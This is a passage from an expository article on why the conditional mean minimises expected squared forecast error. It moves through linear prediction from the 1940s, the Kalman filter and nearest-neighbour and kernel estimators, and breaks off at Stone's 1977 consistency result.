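# The conditional mean as the limit on forecast accuracy, and the difficulty of estimating it from data

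## Why no forecast can beat the conditional mean on squared error

A point forecast is a single number predicting an outcome not yet observed, such as tomorrow's temperature or next month's return on a share. Researchers usually grade such forecasts by squared error. They square the difference between each forecast and its outcome, then average the squares over many cases. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology and found that squared error was the most popular measure overall.

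Under this measure, the best possible forecast is the conditional mean, the average outcome among all cases that share the same information. No other forecast from the same information can have a lower expected squared error, whether the forecaster uses a straight line, a neural network or long experience. This result follows from a few lines of algebra and holds for every probability distribution with a finite variance. However, the algebra does not show how to find the conditional mean, which is hard to estimate with many input variables and limited data. Much of the work on statistical prediction since the 1940s consists of attempts to get close to the minimum error or to find out how far away it is.

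### The information set and the conditional mean

Y is the outcome, and X is the information set, which contains everything the forecaster may use. X can be one number, a list of a thousand numbers or the whole past record of a series. A forecast is a function g(X) that turns this information into a number and gives the same number whenever X is the same. E stands for expectation, the average over all cases weighted by their probabilities.

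The conditional mean is m(X) = E[Y|X]. *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, a chapter of Bruce Hansen's textbook *Econometrics*, introduces it with the hourly wages of 50,742 full-time workers in a US survey of March 2009. The average logarithm of the wage is 2.95 across all workers, 3.05 among men and 2.81 among women. If X is the worker's gender, m(X) therefore takes two values, 3.05 and 2.81. If X is gender and race in three categories, m(X) takes six values, including 3.07 for white men and 2.73 for Black women. Adding years of schooling to X divides the groups further, and white men with twelve years average 2.84. These are all correct conditional means, but they condition on different information.

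When X is continuous, such as age measured exactly, there may be no two people with the same value. Then m(x) is the mean of the conditional density, which is the slice of the joint density at X = x, rescaled so that its total probability is one. m(x) is still an average over like cases, but the group of like cases is infinitely small.

Statisticians also call m the regression function, and engineers call it the MMSE predictor. The letters stand for minimum mean squared error, which is the quantity

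MMSE = E[(Y − m(X))²].

Within a group of cases with the same X, the average squared distance of Y from the group mean is the conditional variance, Var(Y|X). The MMSE is the average of these conditional variances over all groups.

### The proof

Let e = Y − m(X) be the difference between the outcome and the conditional mean. Within any group of cases with the same X, e averages to zero, because m(X) is the average of Y in that group.

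Within a group, X does not vary, so h(X) is constant for any function h. Since e averages to zero in each group, h(X)e does too. Averaging over the groups gives E[h(X)e] = 0 for every h for which the average exists. The conditional mean's error is therefore uncorrelated with anything computed from X.

Take any forecast g(X) and split its error by adding and subtracting m(X):

Y − g(X) = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − g(X)).

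Squaring and averaging gives three terms:

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + 2E[(Y − m(X))(m(X) − g(X))] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²].

In the middle term, Y − m(X) is e, and m(X) − g(X) is a function of X alone. By the previous step their product averages to zero, which leaves

E[(Y − g(X))²] = MMSE + E[(g(X) − m(X))²].

The MMSE does not depend on g. The last term, the excess error, is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if g(X) equals m(X) with probability one. Therefore, no forecast from X can have a smaller expected squared error than m(X), and any other forecast does worse by exactly the average squared difference between it and m(X).

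In the wage data, a forecaster who knows each worker's gender but predicts 2.95 for everyone misses the conditional mean by 0.10 for men, who are 57% of the workers, and by 0.14 for women. The excess error is 0.57 × 0.10² + 0.43 × 0.14², or about 0.014.

The argument does not depend on how the forecaster arrived at g. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) applies the same split to social science predictions, whether they come from statistical learning, human expertise or a mixture of the two. It calls the floor "irreducible error", which depends only on the task, and the excess "learning error", which depends on both the task and the method. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same algebra to large neural networks that developers pretrain on many series before using them on new ones. Its proof requires that the forecast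 depend only on information available before the outcome. If a trace of the outcome leaks into the inputs, the forecast is no longer a function of X, the middle term need not be zero, and the measured error can drop below the MMSE for X without contradicting the theorem.

### Projection, variance and the ceiling on R²

The proof can be read geometrically. We can treat every random quantity with finite variance as an arrow whose squared length is the average of its square, and say that two arrows are at right angles when their product averages to zero. The forecasts that can be built from X form a flat surface, and Y generally lies outside it. *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) states the theorem as a projection, with the conditional mean as the orthogonal projection of Y onto that surface. The zero middle term in the proof means that the error Y − m(X) is at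 right angles to the surface, and the decomposition of the error is Pythagoras's theorem. Linear forecasts form a smaller flat surface inside the larger one, so the best of them can't be closer to Y than m(X) is.

One particular choice of g turns the decomposition into a statement about variance. Let the forecaster ignore X and always answer E[Y], the overall mean. The expected squared error of that forecast is Var(Y), and its excess error is the variance of m(X), so

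Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(m(X)).

This identity, the law of total variance, splits the variation in the outcome into variation within groups that share the same X and variation between the group means. A forecast based on X can account for only the variation between groups.

R², the usual summary of forecast accuracy, is the share of the outcome's variance that a forecast removes: one minus its expected squared error divided by Var(Y). Since the error cannot fall below the MMSE, R² cannot exceed

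ceiling R² = Var(m(X)) / Var(Y) = 1 − MMSE / Var(Y).

Karl Pearson called the square root of this ceiling the correlation ratio. In *On the partial correlation ratio* (1915), he says he first described it in a footnote to a 1903 paper and treated it at length in a 1905 memoir. He wanted one number for the strength of a relationship, whatever the shape of the regression line. When the line is straight, the ratio equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation coefficient. Otherwise it is larger, because outcomes scatter less around a curve through all the group means than around a straight line, as George Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains. *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis* (Domanovitz and Erez, 2019) gives an equivalent definition that suits forecasting, describing the ratio as the highest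 correlation that any function of X can have with Y.

### A worked example

Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X² plus noise that is independent of X, with mean zero and variance 0.1. The conditional mean is m(X) = X², which equals 1, 0 and 1 at the three values. Its average is 2/3 and its variance is 2/3 − 4/9 = 0.222. The variance of Y is 0.222 + 0.1 = 0.322, so no forecast based on X can have an R² above 0.222/0.322, or about 0.69.

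The covariance of X and Y, however, is zero, because the rise in Y on the left cancels the rise on the right. So the best straight line through these data is flat. It forecasts 2/3 everywhere and explains none of the variation in Y.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Excess error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for every X (the best linear forecast) | 0.322 | 0.222 | 0 |
| X itself | 1.433 | 1.333 | −3.45 |
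| 0.9X² | 0.107 | 0.007 | 0.67 |
| X² (the conditional mean) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.69 |

X accounts for more than two-thirds of the variance, but an analyst who tried only linear forecasts would find an R² of zero and might conclude that X is useless. An R² of 0.69 is the highest any forecast from X can reach here, though an analyst might think it mediocre and expect to improve on it.

The ceiling on R² depends on which variable is being forecast. If we forecast X from Y instead, −1 and 1 are equally likely values of X whatever value Y takes, so the conditional mean of X is always zero and the ceiling is zero. Y is still informative about X, since a value near 1 makes X = 0 very unlikely. Domanovitz and Erez therefore consider a ceiling of zero a defect in a general measure of dependence, which should be zero only for independent variables. For squared error, however, zero is correct, because no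 function of Y can forecast X better than the constant zero.

The ceiling R² applies to a particular outcome on a particular scale, and their paper also shows what goes wrong when an analyst may transform the outcome as well as the predictor. Suppose X and Y are whole numbers that share their last binary digit and are otherwise independent and random. X perfectly predicts whether Y is odd or even, so the maximal correlation, which allows transformations of both variables, equals one. But if the numbers have ten binary digits, the ceiling R² for Y itself is only about 0.000003.

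### Events that either happen or do not

For a yes/no event, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average of Y in a group is then the fraction of cases in which the event happens, so the conditional mean is the conditional probability, p(X), and the same bound applies. The average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, 0 or 1, is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. By 1950, meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to verify forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, attributed much of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed scale of goodness.

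A 0/1 outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). For any stated probability q(X) the decomposition therefore reads

expected Brier score = E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] + E[(q(X) − p(X))²].

Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, derive this for clinical risk models, with the same vanishing cross term.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster with no other information does best to forecast 0.3 every day, which gives an ideal (lowest expected) Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If a barometer separates the days into two equally common kinds, with rain probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the ideal score becomes the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. The fall of 0.04 equals the variance of the new forecasts around 0.3. Nakatani and Hashimoto prove that whenever the information set grows, the ideal Brier score falls by exactly as much as the variance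 of the ideal forecasts rises. They add that this need not hold for fitted models, whose forecasts can spread out without following the true risks.

A forecaster who states 0.1 and 0.5 on the right days has no excess error and still scores 0.17. The score alone is not enough to distinguish this forecaster from one who has better instruments but uses them badly. The score also depends on the mix of cases. Where rain probabilities cluster near 0 or 1, the minimum achievable error is much lower, so an equally skilled forecaster gets a better score.

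### How the floor moves with the information

The MMSE depends on the information X that the forecaster has. Suppose a forecaster who has been using X₁ also learns X₂. The old conditional mean m(X₁) is still available as a forecast, so the decomposition applies to it under the larger information set. Its mean squared error, which is the old MMSE, equals the new MMSE plus the average of (m(X₁, X₂) − m(X₁))². Learning X₂ therefore lowers the MMSE by the average squared revision of the forecast, and cannot raise it because that average is never negative.

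Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove the corresponding result for a wide class of forecasts and error measures. Enlarging the information set lowers the expected error of the ideal forecast unless the forecast stays the same. New information can change the conditional distribution, the full set of probabilities for Y, without changing the forecast. In a special case of one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether the outcome comes from a narrow or a wide bell curve, both centred on zero. Someone who sees the coin knows which curve applies but forecasts zero either way.

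Losing information can raise the floor on squared error. If the forecaster in the worked example learns only whether X equals 1, the cases −1 and 0 merge into one group with mean 0.5. The floor rises from 0.1 to 0.267 and the highest achievable R² drops from 0.69 to 0.17, although the process that generates Y has not changed. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) uses this argument to support giving a model every available feature, since each omission can increase the remaining variance and therefore the minimum error of any numerical prediction.

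"Irreducible error" can therefore mislead as a name for the MMSE. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that claims of irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets", and that an outcome predicted badly by one set of features may be easy to predict with another. The objection is right, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives the minimum error only for a given X. The same caution applies to limits on forecasts of whole distributions, which *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) derives in units of information.

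Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into aleatoric, due to chance, and epistemic, due to ignorance, but they disagree on where a missing variable belongs. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems* attributes the error added by a missing variable to epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating classifiers, calls uncertainty aleatoric if more features would remove it, and epistemic only if more training cases would. The decomposition avoids this ambiguity because a missing variable raises the MMSE for the X at hand, while a shortage of training cases raises the excess error.

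### Averages and single cases

The floor applies to the long-run average squared error, so a worse forecast can have a lower error on a single day or in a short test. If the chance of rain is 0.3 every day, the correct forecast is always 0.3. On dry days, which are 70% of the total, its squared error is 0.09, while a forecast of 0 has no error. On wet days, the correct forecast has a squared error of 0.49 and the forecast of 0 has an error of 1. The correct forecast therefore has the lower average, 0.21 compared with 0.30, even though it does worse on most days. If the weather on different days is independent, ten days in a row are all dry about 3% of the time, and always forecasting 0 then gives a perfect score, which is below the floor.

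More information can also make a particular case look less certain. *JUCAL* gives the example of a property sale. On a few basic features, the probability of a sale is close to zero, so there appears to be little uncertainty. Once the forecaster learns that the property is a penthouse on Park Avenue, the probability moves towards 0.5 and the variance p(1 − p) rises to nearly 0.25. For properties of this kind, the old forecast of nearly zero had an expected squared error of about 0.5, so the better-informed forecaster halves the error while reporting more uncertainty. Holzmann and Eulert's theorem shows that even in such cases, the better-informed ideal forecast has an expected error no larger than the old one's, given everything in the larger information set.

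### Other measures of error

The conditional mean is the best forecast when accuracy is measured by squared error. Under absolute error, which averages the distance between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is the conditional median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. In the wage data, the median is $19.23 an hour, but a minority of high earners pulls the mean up to $23.90, which is more than 64% of workers earn. With no information about a worker, the best forecast is $23.90 under squared error and $19.23 under absolute error.

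Gneiting used a simulation to show how badly a mismatch between forecast and error measure can mislead. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters: a "statistician" who knew the process and issued the true conditional mean, an "optimist" who always said 5 and a "pessimist" who always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error the pessimist came first with 0.96, just ahead of the statistician's 0.97. The pessimist's constant forecast had no skill, but it did well on absolute error because the distribution was so skewed that the median was less than half the mean. When the statistician switched to the conditional median, the absolute error fell to 0.86. This matters in practice, since in one 2007 survey of businesses that Gneiting cites, 36% of respondents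 used absolute error, 44% absolute percentage error and only 9% squared error.

Squared error is not the only measure that the conditional mean minimises. Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, identified the whole family. Choose a convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards, and charge a forecast f the following loss when the outcome is y:

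L(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f).

This is the height, at y, of the curve φ above its tangent line at f, and mathematicians call it a Bregman loss. Taking φ(f) = f² gives squared error, and taking φ(f) = −log f gives a loss that econometricians use for variance forecasts. For yes/no events, the family also includes the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

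A short calculation shows why no forecast can beat the conditional mean under any of them. For a group of cases with the same X and mean m, consider the average loss of a forecast f minus the average loss of m. The terms in φ(Y) cancel, leaving φ(m) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(m − f), which is L(f, m). This difference cannot be negative, because a curve that bends upwards never lies below its tangent. It is the excess error of f under the given loss, and for φ(f) = f² it equals (f − m)².

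Banerjee, Guo and Wang also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a loss must be a Bregman loss if the mean is the best constant forecast for every random variable. Absolute error is therefore not a Bregman loss. Gneiting traces this characterisation of the mean to Leonard Savage in 1971, and current work on forecast evaluation, such as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), starts from it. Two imperfect forecasts can still rank differently under different Bregman losses, because each loss measures distance from m differently. Savage also showed that, up to a constant multiple, squared error is the only Bregman loss that treats forecast and outcome symmetrically.

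## Linear prediction from the 1940s

The conditional mean is an average over a joint distribution, which a forecaster rarely knows. Around 1940, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov in the Soviet Union and Norbert Wiener in the United States independently solved the smaller problem of finding the best forecast of a series among all weighted sums of its past values. The weights depend only on covariances, which measure how two variables move together.

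According to Wiener's *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, Kolmogorov concentrated on the smallest error that a linear forecast can have, while Wiener wanted a method for reaching it. He was trying to predict an aeroplane's position so that anti-aircraft guns could shoot ahead of it. Kailath (1974), in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*, dates Wiener's explicit solution to 1942. That year, 300 copies of Wiener's text circulated as a classified memorandum, according to an article in Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015). It was published openly as a book in 1949.

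### Deriving the weights

Suppose there are d inputs, X₁ to X_d, and we have subtracted the mean from every variable. The forecast is a₁X₁ + … + a_dX_d, and e is the outcome minus this forecast. If we raise the weight a_k by a small amount c, the expected squared error becomes

E[(e − cX_k)²] = E[e²] − 2cE[eX_k] + c²E[X_k²].

If e is correlated with X_k, a small c with the same sign as E[eX_k] makes this smaller than E[e²], so the weights were not the best ones. The best weights therefore satisfy E[eX_k] = 0 for every input. Writing out e turns this condition into

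a₁E[X₁X_k] + … + a_dE[X_dX_k] = E[YX_k], for k = 1, …, d.

These are d linear equations in d unknown weights, and the only other quantities in them are covariances. Any weights that solve them are optimal among linear forecasts, by the same projection argument as for the conditional mean, restricted to linear forecasts. The error of the best linear forecast is uncorrelated with the inputs and their weighted sums, but not necessarily with every function of X, as the error of the conditional mean is. If it is correlated with X₁² or X₁X₂, a nonlinear forecast can do better.

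For a time series, the inputs are past values. Kolmogorov and Wiener assumed that the series is stationary, which here means that its mean is constant and the covariance between two values depends only on the time between them. One example is Y(t) = ε(t) + 0.8ε(t−1), where each ε is an independent random shock with variance 0.610, so that Y has variance 1. Neighbouring values have a covariance of 0.488, and values further apart have a covariance of zero. A forecast from Y(t−1) alone gives it a weight of 0.488 and has an expected squared error of 0.762. If we add Y(t−2), the equations give weights of 0.640 and −0.312, and the error falls to 0.688.

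Y(t−2) helps predict Y(t), even though the two are uncorrelated, because it improves the estimate of the shock ε(t−1). Y(t−1) combines ε(t−1), which affects Y(t), with the older shock ε(t−2), which does not. Y(t−2) also contains ε(t−2), so subtracting part of Y(t−2) from Y(t−1) gives a better estimate of ε(t−1). As the forecaster adds more past values, the error falls towards 0.610, the variance of the newest shock.

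*Szegö's Theorem and its Probabilistic Descendants* (Bingham, 2011) describes the Durbin–Levinson algorithm, a standard procedure that adds past values to the prediction one at a time. Each new value multiplies the error by 1 − α², where α is the correlation between that value and the outcome after we remove from both whatever the values in between can predict linearly. In the example, α is −0.312 for Y(t−2), so the error is again 0.762 × (1 − 0.312²) = 0.688.

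### The smallest linear error

Kolmogorov found a formula for the error that remains when the forecaster uses the whole infinite past. It requires the spectral density, w(θ), which describes a stationary series as a mixture of waves and gives the contribution of each frequency θ to the variance. We can compute it from the covariances γ(k) between values k steps apart:

w(θ) = γ(0) + 2γ(1)cos θ + 2γ(2)cos 2θ + …

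The average of w over all frequencies from −π to π is the variance of the series. The smallest one-step error of any linear forecast is

σ² = exp( (1/2π) ∫ log w(θ) dθ ), with the integral running from −π to π.

This is the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula. Averaging logarithms and then exponentiating gives a geometric mean, so the one-step error is the geometric mean of the spectral density, while the variance is its ordinary average. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average and equals it only when all the values are the same. So if every frequency contributes equally, the past does not help a linear forecaster. The more uneven the spectrum, the larger the share of the variance that a linear forecast can explain. In the example above, w ranges from 1.98 at the lowest frequency to 0.02 at the highest, with an average of 1 and a geometric mean of 0.610.

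If the average of log w is minus infinity, for example because a whole band of frequencies is missing, the error is zero and the past determines the next value exactly. Bingham credits Gábor Szegő with proving in 1920–21, in work on polynomial approximation, that the error is positive exactly when this average is finite, and credits Kolmogorov with the formula in 1941. A series may also contain exactly periodic components, which have no spectral density. The past determines them completely, so they add to the variance but not to the error.

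### When the linear forecast is the conditional mean

A linear forecast can reach the MMSE if the outcome and the inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The error e of the best linear forecast is a weighted sum of the outcome and the inputs, and it is uncorrelated with every input. It is therefore independent of X, so it averages to zero in every group of cases with the same X. The best linear forecast thus equals the group mean, m(X), and no nonlinear method can improve on it.

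Linear forecasts can also be optimal without Gaussian variables. Consider the autoregression

Y(t) = 0.95·Y(t−1) + noise,

where the noise has mean zero, variance 1 and any shape of distribution, and is independent of the past. The conditional mean of the next value is 0.95 times the current one. Applying the rule h times gives a forecast of 0.95^h times the current value for h steps ahead. The variance of this forecast is 0.95^(2h) times the variance of Y, so the ceiling R² is 0.95^(2h).

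This ceiling is 0.90 at one step, 0.36 at ten steps and below 0.01 at fifty. The rest of the variance comes from noise that has not yet occurred. The MMSE is 1 at one step and 1 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(2(h−1)) at h steps. At ten steps it is 6.58, compared with a variance of 10.26 for the series. Wiener gives a general version of this sum, in which the weights are the effects of a single shock on later values of the series.

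A high R² at one step takes little skill with this series. Always predicting no change gives 0.900, close to the ceiling of 0.9025. At ten steps, the same rule gives only 0.20.

### The Kalman filter

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a way to update a linear estimate without going back over all past observations. He assumed a hidden state, such as the position and velocity of a satellite, that changes by a linear rule with random shocks, and noisy observations that depend linearly on it. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes the new estimate as a weighted combination of the old estimate, carried forward, and the state suggested by the new observation alone. If the first has an error variance of 4 and the second an independent error with variance 1, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combination has an error variance of 0.8. Kalman and Bucy (1961) wrote that the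 novelty was in combining two familiar ideas, state transitions and linear filtering as projection. *From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering* (2017) identifies earlier examples of recursive prediction in 1958 papers by Swerling and Blum. If the model and its variances are correct, the filter gives the best linear estimate for any error distribution with finite variance, and when the errors are Gaussian, that estimate is also the conditional mean. *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (2024) quotes sources from several fields to document the common but mistaken belief that the filter is only a heuristic when errors are not Gaussian.

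### Where linear forecasts fall short

Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, give a simple series that defeats every linear method:

Y(t) = √|Y(t−1)| + noise,

with independent noise of mean zero. The conditional mean is √|Y(t−1)|, and no weighted sum of past values equals it. Whatever the weights, some excess error remains, and a longer record does not remove it. They add that the Kalman filter, the popular ARMA time-series models and predictors based on spectral analysis all produce forecasts of this linear kind.

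The excess error of a linear predictor depends on the size of the noise. If the noise is small, the series stays close to 1, where the square-root curve is almost a straight line with slope ½. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a second-order expansion of the curve gives an excess error of about 0.06% of the MMSE. If the noise is large enough to push the series below zero, a line fits much worse because the conditional mean rises on both sides of zero.

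McElroy and Das (2020), in *Nonlinear prediction via Hermite transformation*, calculated the gap for several non-Gaussian series. They started from a Gaussian series Z of the form ε(t) + θε(t−1), scaled to variance 1, and transformed each value by squaring it, exponentiating it or applying the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. They then compared the best linear forecast of the transformed series with the conditional mean given 100 past values of Z. All the parameters were known, so the comparison contains no estimation error. For θ = 0.8, their errors imply the following values of R²:

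| Transformation | Linear error | Error of the conditional mean | Linear error is higher by | Linear R² | R² of the conditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.880 | 1.695 | 11% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Exponential | 3.927 | 3.373 | 16% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Logistic | 0.0274 | 0.0266 | 3% | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The logistic function is nearly straight over the range where most values of Z fall, so a linear forecast loses little accuracy. For the exponential, a 16% difference in error corresponds to a rise in R² from 0.16 to 0.28, since most of the variance is unpredictable either way. The gap also varies with how strongly the series depends on its past, and at θ = 0.2 it is below 1% for all three transformations.

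The 11% gain for squares is probably more than a forecaster could achieve in practice. The method assumes an invertible transformation, which would preserve all the information in Z, but squaring removes the sign. The nonlinear forecast in the table uses the signs of past values of Z, while the linear forecast uses only their squares. The 11% is therefore an upper limit on the gain for someone who sees only the squares.

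In the exponential case, the forecaster takes logarithms and makes the best linear forecast Ẑ of the next logarithm, with error variance V. The conditional mean of the original variable is then exp(Ẑ + V/2). Exponentiating the forecast without adding V/2 gives the conditional median, which at θ = 0.8 is 26% below the conditional mean.

### Why forecasters used only covariances

With d inputs, a linear forecast requires d(d+1)/2 variances and covariances among the inputs and another d covariances with the outcome. For 100 inputs, that is 5,150 numbers. A full joint distribution of 100 variables that can each take only two values assigns a probability to each of about 10³⁰ combinations. If the series is stationary, a linear forecast from 100 past values needs only the variance and 100 covariances, and the Durbin–Levinson algorithm finds the weights in a number of steps that grows with d² instead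 of d³.

Györfi and colleagues consider linear methods well suited to the period before about 1970, when data sets were small and computing power was scarce. Wiener preferred them partly because he wanted to build the forecaster as an electrical circuit, and a network of coils, resistors and capacitors can carry out a linear operation directly.

Linear forecasts also have a theoretical justification when only the covariances are known. Any set of covariances is consistent with a Gaussian distribution, so the variables might be jointly Gaussian, in which case every nonlinear forecast has a higher error than the best linear one. The error of the best linear forecast is therefore the lowest that a forecaster who knows only the covariances can guarantee.

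Wiener ended his survey by conceding that the theory assumes perfect knowledge of the statistics of the past, which is "in fact never available". A forecaster must estimate the covariances, and errors in them cause errors in the weights. Under standard assumptions, fitting d weights by least squares to n independent cases raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly d/n. With 100 inputs and 1,000 cases, the increase is about 10%, nearly as much as the increase from restricting the forecast of the squared series to a linear one.

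## Averaging over similar cases, and the curse of dimensionality, 1951 to 1982

The definition of the conditional mean suggests a way to forecast without assuming a linear relationship. A forecaster can find past cases whose inputs resemble the present ones and average their outcomes. *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method* (Biau and Devroye, 2015) describes the idea as "rummaging through old data for the closest match".

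Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges proposed a method of this kind in a 1951 report for the US Air Force, although they used it to classify cases rather than to forecast a number. By 1982 statisticians had proved that such averages converge to the conditional mean for every distribution with a finite variance, and had worked out how fast an estimator can converge when the conditional mean is smooth. A few hundred or a few thousand cases can be enough with one or two inputs, but the number needed can reach a trillion with twenty.

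### Three ways to choose similar cases

The data are n past cases, (X₁, Y₁) to (Xₙ, Yₙ), where Xᵢ now stands for the whole list of d inputs in case i. We assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true of successive values of a time series. A local average is a forecast of the form

m̂(x) = W₁(x)Y₁ + … + Wₙ(x)Yₙ,

where the weights are large for cases near x and small or zero for the rest. Györfi (2013), in *Nonparametric Statistics*, covers the three standard ways of choosing them.

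A partition estimate divides the possible inputs into cells, such as ten-year age bands or the squares of a grid, and forecasts the average outcome in the cell that contains x:

m̂(x) = (sum of Yᵢ over the cases in x's cell) / (number of cases in x's cell).

The average wages by gender, race and schooling quoted earlier are of this type, with each group of workers as a cell.

A kernel estimate centres the group on x:

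m̂(x) = Σ YᵢK((x − Xᵢ)/h) / Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h).

The number h, called the bandwidth, sets the radius of the group, and the function K sets the weights within it. Distances in K are measured in units of h. If K is 1 up to distance one and 0 beyond, the forecast is the plain average of the outcomes for all cases within h of x. The Epanechnikov kernel, 1 − u² at distance u up to one, gives closer cases more weight. Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published the kernel estimate in 1964.

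The k-nearest-neighbour estimate fixes the number of cases instead of the radius. It averages the outcomes of the k cases closest to x:

m̂(x) = (Y₍₁₎ + … + Y₍ₖ₎)/k,

where Y₍₁₎ is the outcome of the closest case, Y₍₂₎ that of the next, and so on. The group is therefore small where data are plentiful and wide where they are scarce.

The three methods can give different forecasts from the same data. Suppose five past cases have inputs 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 and outcomes 3, 5, 6, 10 and 12, and we want a forecast at x = 5.4. A partition into the cells 0–5 and 5–10 averages the outcomes at 7 and 9 and gives 11. It leaves out the closest case, at 4, which lies just across the boundary. The plain kernel with h = 2 averages the outcomes at 4 and 7 and gives 8. The three-nearest-neighbour method averages the outcomes at 4, 7 and 2 and gives 7.

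Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates also depend on the units of the inputs. If one input is age in years and another is income in dollars, differences in income will dominate the distance between cases, so analysts usually rescale the inputs first.

### Bias and variance

A different sample of n cases would give a different m̂(x). Averaged over all possible samples, the squared distance between m̂(x) and m(x) has two parts:

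E[(m̂(x) − m(x))²] = Var(m̂(x)) + (E[m̂(x)] − m(x))².

The variance comes from noise in the outcomes that the forecaster averaged. The squared bias arises because the neighbours' inputs differ slightly from x, and so their conditional means differ too. Averaging the sum of these two terms over x gives the expected excess error.

The size of the group affects the two parts in opposite directions. A group of radius h in d dimensions contains a number of cases proportional to nh^d, and the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of cases in it. If m changes by at most C per unit of distance, the bias is at most Ch. Therefore

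expected excess error ≈ c₁/(nh^d) + c₂h²,

where c₁ depends on the noise and c₂ on how steeply m can change.

Györfi shows the trade-off with 200 simulated cases that have one input between −1 and 1 and a curved conditional mean. The table gives each method's excess error at three settings, with the setting in brackets.

| Method | Group too small | Good choice | Group too large |
|---|---|---|---|
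| Partition (cell width) | 0.0624 (0.03) | 0.0036 (0.1) | 0.0132 (0.5) |
| Epanechnikov kernel (h) | 0.0316 (0.03) | 0.0036 (0.1) | 0.0126 (0.5) |
| Nearest neighbours (k) | 0.0117 (3) | 0.0042 (12) | 0.0099 (50) |

The noise in this simulation implies an MMSE of about 0.046. At a good setting, each of the three methods has a total error within 10% of that minimum. With cells of width 0.03, the partition estimate has a total error more than twice the minimum. Those cells contain three cases on average, but some are empty, and the estimate there is zero by convention.

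Setting the derivative of the error formula with respect to h to zero shows that the best h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)). The excess error is then proportional to n^(−2/(d+2)), so it falls as n^(−2/3) with one input and much more slowly, as n^(−1/6), with ten.

The best h or k also depends on c₁ and c₂, which the forecaster does not know. Leave-one-out cross-validation is an old solution. For each candidate k, the analyst forecasts every past outcome from the k nearest other cases, then keeps the k with the smallest average squared error. The expected value of this average is the noise variance plus the excess error. The noise variance is the same for every k, so differences between the averages reflect differences in excess error. Azadkia (2019), in *Optimal Choice of k for k-Nearest Neighbor Regression*, proved that if the noise rarely takes extreme values, the k chosen this way has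 an excess error within a multiple of √(log n / n) of the best possible, even if the analyst does not know how smooth m is.

### Cover's factor of two

In 1968 Thomas Cover worked out how a forecast from a fixed number of neighbours performs as the data grow without limit. Take the simplest case, in which the forecaster copies the outcome of the single nearest case, at x′. Write the new outcome as m(x) + e and the old one as m(x′) + e′. The forecast error is

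(m(x) − m(x′)) + (e − e′).

As n grows, x′ approaches x and, under mild conditions, the first bracket goes to zero. The noise terms e and e′ are independent, and in the limit both have variance Var(Y|X = x), so their difference has variance 2 Var(Y|X = x). Averaging over x gives an expected squared error of twice the MMSE.

With k neighbours, the forecaster subtracts the average of k old noise terms, which has a variance of Var(Y|X = x)/k. The limit is therefore

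(1 + 1/k) × MMSE.

If there is enough data for all k neighbours to be close to x, averaging over ten neighbours brings the error within 10% of its lowest possible value, and averaging over a hundred brings it within 1%, for any number of inputs.

A factor of two can be a large loss when outcomes are hard to predict. In the earlier example with Y = X² plus noise, the ceiling R² is 0.69, but the limiting R² is 0.38 with one neighbour and 0.66 with ten. A one-neighbour forecast has a limiting R² of 2R*² − 1, where R*² is the ceiling. If the ceiling is below one half, this is negative, so copying the most similar case does worse than always forecasting the overall mean. With k neighbours, the ceiling must exceed 1/(k + 1) for the method to beat the overall mean. If X can explain only 1% of the variance, the forecaster needs at least 100 neighbours to beat it, even with unlimited data.

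### Stone's proof of universal consistency

Cover's formula suggests letting k grow with the data. But k must not grow too fast, or the group will include cases far from x. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that nearest-neighbour forecasts reach the MMSE in the limit if

k → ∞ and k/n → 0.

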